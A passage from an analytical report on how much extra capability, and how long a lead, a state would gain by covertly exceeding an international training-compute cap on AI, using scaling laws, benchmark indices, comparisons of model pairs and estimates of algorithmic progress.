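The correction also helps show how much capability a given cut in loss brings, which loss data alone could not. Under the Chinchilla formula, the corrected compute is another way of writing the reducible loss, so the straight line means that the horizon is proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power −2.9. A 2x excess cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent, which goes with a horizon about 37 percent longer. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that the distance of the loss from its floor matters more than the loss itself, and it makes the tiny changes in the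 loss table look less trivial.

Some curvature remained after the correction. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve whose elasticity, β × C^ρ, can change with scale. Here C is compute, and ρ = 0 would mean a constant elasticity. The best-fitting ρ was negative, so the elasticity falls as compute grows, and R² rose to 0.972. But an extra parameter almost always improves a fit, and with only two families they call the evidence weak. In their forecast of what happens when compute growth slows, the curved version delays the arrival of one-week horizons by seven years instead of two. For a treaty, a falling elasticity would mean that exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP by a given ratio adds less capability than exceeding a cap of 10^24 by the same ratio. If the elasticity had dropped to 0.3, for example, a 10x excess would double the horizon instead of nearly tripling it.

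### Fitting test scores directly

Both estimates so far pass through an artificial scale. Researchers can also fit a benchmark's score straight to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20 and found that accuracy Q followed

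−ln(Q) = A / F^α,

where F is again compute and A and α differ by benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that random guessing counts as zero. Fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of two percentage points. It beat the usual detour of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, whose relative errors were about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

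The exponent α runs from about 0.13 for WebQS, a set of factual questions, to 0.37 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The column headings in the published table of coefficients do not match the equation, so these values come from reading the columns as e^(−α) and ln A, which gives sensible scores. With these exponents, if a permitted model scores 50 percent, its covert counterpart would score 53 to 59 percent with 2x the compute, 60 to 75 percent with 10x and 68 to 88 percent with 100x. The gentle and steep examples on Ho's scale span about the same range.

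A defender of SIGNIFICANT will care more about tasks that the permitted model nearly always fails. If that model succeeds 5 percent of the time, the same exponents give success rates of 6 to 10 percent at 2x the compute, 11 to 28 percent at 10x and 19 to 58 percent at 100x. For the skills that improve fastest with compute, ten times the compute could raise success from one try in twenty to more than one in four. Krajewski and colleagues caution that such predictions become reliable only once a model is large enough to score clearly above chance, so the formula is least certain for tasks like these.

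The results also show that a slope applies only to one mixture of training data, because more compute adds little capability in a field that the training text barely covers. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of general web text, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, while their scores on eight other tests still rose smoothly with compute.

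Those were small laboratory models without post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses results for thousands of finished models from 2022 to 2026, most of them open models that other people had adapted. It estimates the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute if post-training goes well, by fitting a sigmoid to the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each level of compute. It does not use the very best score because that can mislead. For example, one adapted version of a tiny Llama model scored 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test, while the next best version scored 36 percent.

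A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, could reach roughly these scores using the methods of the period: 83 percent on following instructions (IFEval), 70 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 56 percent on a broad knowledge exam (MMLU-Pro), 54 percent on the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Scores rise with compute beyond the cap, but not by much more than they vary for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues used one period's boundary to predict the scores of the next period's models, a boundary that ignored compute had an error only about a quarter larger than the sigmoid's.

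### The gains side by side

The table lists the estimates used to calculate the gain for each excess ratio. k ranges from 0.12, the lowest family slope, to 0.22, which Ho and colleagues got by fitting one line to every model whose compute they knew. The upper figure is probably too high because it includes some gains that came from better methods rather than more compute.

| What changes | Basis | 2x | 10x | 100x |
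|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | Ho and colleagues, k = 0.168 | +0.12 | +0.39 | +0.77 |
| Capability units, range | Ho and colleagues, k = 0.12 to 0.22 | +0.08 to 0.15 | +0.28 to 0.51 | +0.55 to 1.01 |
| Steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Ho and colleagues, k = 0.168 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| ECI points | Ho and colleagues, converted by the anchors | +3 | +9 to 11 | +18 to 23 |
| Time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues, elasticity 0.454 | ×1.4 | ×2.8 | ×8 |
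| Time horizon | Ho and colleagues, elasticity 0.62 | ×1.5 | ×4.2 | ×17 |
| Accuracy, if 50% at the cap | Krajewski and colleagues | 53 to 59% | 60 to 75% | 68 to 88% |
| Accuracy, if 5% at the cap | Krajewski and colleagues | 6 to 10% | 11 to 28% | 19 to 58% |

A 2x excess in compute yields only a small gain, even at the highest estimated slope. At 10x the gain is clear by every measure, though still smaller than the 0.55 units by which the best models improved in a typical year. At 100x the choice of slope starts to matter, because the estimated gain is about half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at the low end and nearly all of it at the high end.

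### How far the slope can be trusted

Twelve models in three families from one company are thin evidence for a number this important, but other evidence gives similar values. When Ho and colleagues included models trained partly on other models' output, this added Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, and the average barely changed, to 0.1625. They also ran a regression on all models that estimated separate effects for compute and release date. Its results imply a slope of about 0.12, just over half of the 0.22 they got when they ignored dates. Compute and methods rose together so closely that the regression cannot separate their effects cleanly, but it suggests the true slope is more likely below 0.22 than above it.

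The families are also old, and small by current standards. The Llama 3.1 models, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, range from 7 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits caps of 10^24 and 10^25 well. A cap of 10^27 is more than 25 times the compute of the largest model, and a 100x violation of that cap is more than 2,500 times. The slope at that scale is a guess. These models also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum post argues that slopes measured when pretraining dominated will probably not carry over once reinforcement learning makes up a similar share of training.

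Newer methods could make the slope steeper. Ho and colleagues assume that progress raises b, which lifts models of every size equally, but an invention that works best at large scale would raise k instead. They lacked the data to test this. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of steepening in mathematics, where the attainable score of recent models rose mainly at high compute and hardly at all for small models. That counts against premise 3 of MARGINAL, that the slope does not steepen near the cap. Yet among the leading commercial models with known compute, their data show no gain from compute on competition mathematics and a clear gain on GPQA. Differences in training methods may have hidden the effect of compute on the mathematics tests, where strong models also have little room left to improve. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way of training, accounts for this shrinking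 room in its measure of efficiency by assuming that each further point takes more compute as a score nears 100 percent.

Benchmark scores can mislead because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies publish their scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. The difference could be due to chance, but it is as large as the gain from a 2x excess.

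The most serious doubt is whether a single number can measure capability. The number predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with results from more than 40 models, Ho's formula explains 81 percent of the variation on average. The number also doesn't depend much on who builds the scale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an index made from other benchmarks, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. But two averages can agree closely and still both miss a particular skill. Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI itself notes that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and it publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

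Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95 percent of the differences between models on six benchmarks, and only the strongest factor rose clearly with compute. This suggests that extra compute mostly raises general ability, while a model's particular strengths come from its training data and post-training. A covert developer could still specialize its model in hacking, but so could a developer who stays under the cap. The slope can therefore understate how dangerous a covert model is without understating how much of that danger comes from the compute above the cap.

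## What real compute gaps between models have produced

The estimate of the compute slope is based mostly on a dozen Llama models, but outsiders can test it on other companies' models. If they know roughly how much training compute two models used, they can use the slope to predict the gap between the models' scores, then compare that prediction with the actual gap.

Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for many models alongside estimates of their training compute. Its table gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points, so that version is the index's lower anchor, and one unit on Ho's scale equals about 24 ECI points. The predicted gain from a tenfold rise in compute is therefore 9.2 points at the average slope, 6.6 at the lowest slope of the three Llama families, and 11.0 at the highest.

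Comparing successive generations of models overstates the effect of compute, because methods improve too. Comparing rival models released at the same time can understate it, because the company with less compute may have trained its model on a stronger model's outputs, hired better researchers or concentrated on the skills that benchmarks measure.

### One company, one date

Comparing models that a single company released at the same time largely avoids both problems. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 32 times the compute of the smallest and scores 13.5 points higher, close to the 13.8 the slope predicts. This is hardly an independent test, because Llama 3.1 is one of the families used to estimate the slope. The smallest model's score is also uncertain and could lie anywhere from 105 to 121. Llama 3.1 had an unexplained low slope on Ho's original scale, but the newer scores ease that worry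 by putting it in line with the older families.

Two models that OpenAI released two days apart in August 2025, GPT-5 and the freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b, provide a better test. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute. The slope predicts a gap of 10.4 points, and the actual gap is 9.2. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the two training methods were. The comparison overstates the effect of compute if OpenAI kept its best methods out of gpt-oss-120b, and understates it if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on a stronger model's outputs.

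### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is the best-known attempt to improve a model mainly by adding compute. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4 on Ho's scale. The slope predicts a gain of 0.39 units from a tenfold increase in compute and 0.49 units from an 18-fold increase. In ECI points, the actual gain was 11.8, and the predicted gain from an 18-fold increase is 11.6.

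This match is suspicious because the two models are almost two years apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, so GPT-4.5 should have gained about another 0.6 units. Either the extra compute added less than the slope predicts, or GPT-4.5 lacked most of the period's improvements in methods.

The best models of late 2024 and 2025 owed much of their progress to training in reasoning, or working through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had no such training. tmychow's post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compares GPT-4.5 with a trend that leaves reasoning out. It fits benchmark scores to the pretraining compute of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, and extends the trend from GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scores on or slightly above that trend. But the post assumes a tenfold increase in compute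 from GPT-4, and an 18-fold increase would have raised the predicted scores.

Some evidence also suggests that extra compute raised scores less at this scale. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, none with reasoning training. They fitted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, to the sum of the effects of its compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. To keep the effects additive, they converted scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. A tenfold rise in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a corrected score of 50 percent to 69 percent. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, it adds only 0.47, which raises the same score to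 61 percent.

Their breakdown also makes GPT-4.5 look like a poor use of compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their period, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute alone should have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's own methods 0.3, so GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 short. Much of that shortfall probably comes from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure. Using Epoch AI's figure instead reduces the shortfall to about 0.5.

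GPT-5 came out five months after GPT-4.5 and used about a sixth of its compute. The slope predicts that a cut of that size would lower the score by 7 points, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. At the same slope, a gain equal to that 19-point difference would require more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI explained the reversal in September 2025. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5, whose pretraining cost about $200 million. A tenfold reduction in compute is equivalent to 9 points on the index, about half the difference. The rest may come from better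 data, GPT-4.5's own shortfall and the index, since Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments at that scale, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. A state with a secret cluster could face the same problem, and ten times the permitted compute would be of limited use if its best methods worked only on smaller models.

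### The pairs side by side

The table compares each newer or larger model with the older or smaller one, and all gains are in ECI points. The predictions use the average slope and assume no change in methods.

| Pair | Months apart | Compute ratio | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to 405B | 0 | 32x | +13.8 | +13.5 | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5 | 0 | 13x | +10.4 | +9.2 | −1.2 |
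| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 6 | 12x | +9.8 | +8.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 | 18x | +11.6 | +11.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 | 0.17x | −7.0 | +12.3 | +19.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 5 | 1.4x | +1.4 | +8.3 | +6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 11 | 1.3x | +1.0 | +13.3 | +12.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.5 | 3 | 1.4x | +1.3 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 15x | +10.9 | +16 | +5 |

GPT-6 Astra is the most informative model of 2026 because outsiders have an estimate of its compute (nearly 10^27 FLOP) and OpenAI raised compute and improved its methods together. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists it at 166 points in September 2026. The extra compute should have added 11 points and thirteen months of better methods almost 8, for a total of almost 19. The actual gain was slightly lower, at 16 points, and a factor-of-two error in the compute estimate would explain the difference.

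Within a year, better methods can improve models as much as a tenfold rise in compute. With hardly any more compute, DeepSeek gained 13 points in eleven months, about as much as Meta gained by making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger. The leading companies also depended on compute less than their spending suggests. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

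The slope may flatten past 10^26 FLOP, judging by the three pairs that pass that level through a large rise in compute. Subtracting 7 points a year for better methods leaves about 5 of Grok 3's 8 points, 8 of Astra's 16, and none of GPT-4.5's gain. All three results are below the prediction. This supports premise 3 of MARGINAL, that the slope does not steepen near the cap, at least for a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The evidence is weak because better methods could add anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and a model without reasoning training would have gained less from them.

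### Rivals of the same date

GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same week. GPT-4.5 used more than eleven times as much compute but scores 4 points lower, whereas the slope would have put it almost 10 points ahead. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and also scores lower.

What developers focus on explains part of this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Claude model. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, while GPT-4.5's extra compute went into predicting general text, which improves coding only indirectly.

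Mertens and colleagues measured differences in efficiency between developers as the factor by which the less efficient one would have to multiply its compute to catch up. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times. Models from the same company also differ, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and by 186 on competition mathematics. These factors are so large partly because compute affects scores only weakly. The factor of 41 corresponds to the difference between 50 and 78 percent on the exam.

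Even so, a covert developer whose training goes badly could easily lose the advantage of a tenfold excess in compute. This is consistent with another finding by Mertens and colleagues, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, because that finding covers an increase in compute of almost 5,000-fold (about 500-fold with Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5). Over that range, compute outweighs everything else even if performance rises only slowly with it, but over a factor of 2 or 10 it often doesn't.

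### How far the followers trail

Comparisons between pairs of models are noisy, but the gaps between groups of developers have lasted for years. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two trailing groups overlap.

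Epoch AI compares 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months, so the average lag in months and the average gap in points don't quite match. The lag probably measures how long a new open model took to match an older closed one, while the gap also covers the time before the next open release, when the leading closed models move further ahead again.

Newer estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones disagree. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap shrank from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October. It also reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, so the two measures differ by more than the supposed change. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates the lag at two to three months.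 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

The gap also depends on the skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking, including turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). If the test is about three times as steep as WinoGrande, that is a difference of 15 ECI points, nearly double the usual gap between open and closed models. The lag looks less dramatic in months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open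 models trailed by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, an estimate it repeats in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The best comparison of compute is between companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap between the countries is smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is a threefold difference, not counting the better quality of the American chips. CSIS argues that the national total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and thinks China can already match the largest American training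 runs of about 100,000 chips. Likewise, a state under a treaty gains less from hidden chips if it scatters them among several teams than if it pools them.

### Two readings of the lag

A tenfold gap in compute should produce a gap of about 9 points, and open models trail by 8. The simplest reading, which supports MARGINAL, is that the difference in compute explains the whole gap and that ten times the compute gives a lead of several months.

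On the other reading, the followers stay close only because the leaders' ideas and outputs reach them. Leaders ought to be ahead in methods as well as compute, since they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. If the followers trail by no more than we would expect from their compute, something must be offsetting the leaders' other advantages.

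Distillation is the most likely explanation. A developer trains its own model on many answers from a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on graduate-level science questions and more than a hundredfold on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version came close to R1 on a mathematics test, scoring 92.8 percent to R1's 97.3, but fell well behind on the science questions, scoring 49.1 percent to R1's 71.5. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with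 a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it.

Ideas also spread between companies through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, other companies followed within months. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute and scored only 3 points lower, compared with the 9 points expected from the slope. But leaders can also borrow from followers, especially from open models. And MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to do research despite being able to copy.

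The two readings differ on what would happen if the copying stopped. The lag should stay at several months if it comes only from compute, but grow if copying has been keeping it short. The current crackdown on distillation may show which is right, but export controls are tightening the supply of chips at the same time, so the result will be hard to interpret. The hacking scores fit the second reading slightly better, since leading companies restrict that skill and leave followers less to copy. However, Moonshot may have given hacking a lower priority.

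### What a covert developer can copy

On the first reading, a covert model with 10 times the permitted compute would be about as far ahead of the best permitted model as GPT-5.5 was ahead of GPT-5. With twice the permitted compute, its lead would be about 3 points, similar to GPT-5's lead over Grok 4. These estimates assume that the covert team's methods are as good as those used for the permitted model. The team can keep up by reading what everyone else publishes and downloading open models.

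A cheating state can also distill from stronger models. It would gain little from this under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because no other model would be much stronger than its covert one. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, it could distill from far stronger pre-treaty models such as Astra. Suppose distillation triples effective compute. If everyone may distill, permitted and covert models improve equally and the gap stays the same. If the treaty forbids distillation and only the cheating state does it, a 10x excess in compute becomes 30x in effective compute, and the state's lead grows from 9 points to almost 14. A developer that stayed within the cap but distilled illicitly would gain more than 4 points, which is more than it would gain from a 2x excess in compute.

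The second reading makes a covert lead look more valuable, because a secret project could copy its rivals without being copied. Today's leaders sell access to their models, publish some of their methods and lose staff to competitors. A secret project would do as little of this as possible. Its rivals could not distill from its model without access, and they would not know that a new capability was possible, which is often what prompts others to try. CSIS expects China to conceal major advances this way and thinks the United States might discover them only one to two years later. That delay is a guess about strategy rather than a measurement, but it is much longer than the four-to-seven-month lag between developers who can see one another's products.

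Secrecy also makes research harder. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A state that could hide only enough chips for the final run would have to rely on published methods, or test its own on small models and hope they still worked at full size. A state that hid enough for a research program would need several times as many chips, so inspectors would have that much more to find.

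## Algorithmic progress and how long an excess lasts

A covert model loses its lead as permitted developers improve their methods. How long that takes depends on algorithmic progress, the yearly factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability. If the factor is 6, a developer can use 10^24 FLOP this year to match a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP last year.

### Estimating the yearly factor

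Researchers infer the factor from finished models, because nobody retrains the same model every year with new methods. The simplest way is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and see how fast the compute fell. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimates from this example that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. Other pairs give absurd results, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out a month apart. Ho estimates that GPT-5, the later model, roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, and at that pace the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

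Ho and colleagues used their equation C = k × ln(F) + b, where b is the quality of the methods. With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. Raising capability that much through compute alone would take exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute, so they put algorithmic progress at roughly 6x a year. This estimate depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 slope gives 4x and the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20x, because a smaller k means that less of the improvement came from compute and more came from methods. Including the margins of error for each model family, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

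Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by 3.5x a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2x to 37x. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At their elasticity of 0.454, effective compute must grow 14-fold a year to produce that trend. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves 3.5x for methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites newer METR data in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the same calculation gives about 14x a year for methods.

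### Why the estimates disagree

Earlier estimates put algorithmic progress at about 3x or 4x a year, but the central figures in newer work range from 2.1x to 20x. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found 3x for pretraining, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more sources that agree, one of them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho's best guess is now 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Tadepalli pools four estimates into 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed the progress from 2012 to 2023 invention by invention and could account for only 2.1x a year.

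These numbers partly measure different things. The MIRI figure measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up is fast partly because followers can copy from the leader. Tadepalli's figure mainly measures the compute needed to run a model at a given level, not to train it. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues leaves out post-training, including the large gain from reasoning.

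The estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. In the same data, counting only major developers, the compute of the smallest model to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold in about two years, or 7x a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 90x a year. These record-setting small models used good methods, but some also benefited from luck, copying a stronger model or training aimed at the exam.

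Under the full MIRI post, a commenter objected that a method can't be reliable if its results for single capability levels range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The author conceded that nobody should trust the exact number, but replied that most of the results, even at the low end, exceed the older estimate of 3x. That seems fair for catch-up. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that on four of six benchmarks, the attainable scores they had fitted to older models still held for newer ones, with an error below 2 percent, while attainable scores in mathematics kept rising. So progress at fixed compute may be much slower in some skills than in others.

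Much of the progress may also come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better training text explains a large part of the gap, including text that other models wrote. The compute used to generate that model-written text usually isn't counted in a model's training total. If a treaty counted compute the same way, developers could gain capability from compute that the cap doesn't cover.

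### From a ratio to months

Suppose permitted developers always train right up to the cap and their methods improve g-fold a year. After t years, a permitted run achieves as much as a run of g^t times the cap would have achieved at the start. It matches a covert model with excess ratio R when g^t = R, so

t = ln R / ln g.

At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 5.9x a year, a 2x excess lasts about 5 months, a 10x excess 16 months and a 100x excess 31 months.

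| Basis | Progress per year | 2x lasts (months) | 10x lasts (months) | 100x lasts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 11 | 37 | 74 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 9 | 30 | 60 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| Ho and colleagues | 5.9x | 5 | 16 | 31 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10x | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| MIRI (catch-up) | 20x | 3 | 9 | 18 |

The duration in the bottom row is probably too short for a covert model, because rivals can't copy from it. Those in the top two rows are probably too long, because they leave out or barely count post-training. In the three middle rows, a 10x excess lasts one to two years and a 2x excess lasts four to seven months. Those rows still understate the uncertainty, because a 10x excess could last from 7 to 40 months over Ho's 80 percent interval.

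### Why a cap makes the lead last longer

In an open race the same excess lasts less time, because rivals add compute while they improve their methods. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on Ho's scale. At a slope of 0.168, that equals a 26-fold yearly rise in effective compute, which is 5.9x from better methods multiplied by about 4.5x from larger training runs. A developer with 2x the compute of its rivals would therefore be 2.5 months ahead, one with 10x would be 8 months ahead, and one with 100x would be 17 months ahead.

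Under a cap, permitted compute stops growing, so permitted models improve only through better methods. They gain about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55 and take almost twice as long to close the same gap with a covert model, even though that model is no better than it would have been in a race without a cap.

More recent data give nearly the same figures for the race. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A 10x excess adds about 9 points, or 8 months of progress at that pace. A 2x excess adds just over 2 months, and a 100x excess adds 16.

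The pace under a cap is harder to update, because nobody knows how much of the 14 points came from compute. If the leaders' compute grew fivefold a year, it contributed 6.4 points, and the other 7.6 imply that methods improved 6.7-fold a year, close to the older estimate. But Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If compute contributed nothing, methods improved about 33-fold a year, and a 10x excess would last only 8 months, with or without a cap. The true rate is presumably between these two figures, which fits Ho's guess of 10-fold a year.

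Progress may also slow. Models without reasoning training had advanced by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 10x excess was worth 18 months even in an open race. If a treaty were signed just after a breakthrough like reasoning, covert leads would fade quickly while developers exploited the breakthrough, and more slowly once they had exhausted its gains.

### Permitted models keep improving

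Algorithmic progress shortens a covert lead, but it also weakens the treaty. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP allows a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. With progress of 5.9x a year, permitted models would reach Astra's level in just under four years, and a state that trained at ten times the cap would get there in about two and a half. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of progress from 3x to 60x a year, concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as methods improve. It also warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor, or even on a single consumer graphics chip.

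Negotiators could hold permitted capability constant by lowering the cap, but they would have to lower it 5.9-fold every year. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, in 31 months. Lowering the cap would also make cheating more rewarding, because permitted models would no longer improve and catch up with covert ones. A state that trained one covert model before the cap came down would keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasted.

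The months in the table describe a single violation. A state that trains a new covert model every year can also use the latest published methods, so its lead stays the same size. At 10x, it would stay about 16 months ahead of permitted developers. But it would have to keep its hidden chips running undetected year after year, whereas a one-off violator could train for a month and dismantle the site. If secrecy halves the efficiency of its methods, its lead shrinks to 11 months.

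### Improvements that need scale

All of this assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by undoing the improvements in a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, one at a time. They measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. Together, the modern design and training choices reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a larger reduction, by a factor of 21.7.

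They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Extending the results to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, they put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and amount of training text, while the other changes they counted add a combined factor of only 2.6.

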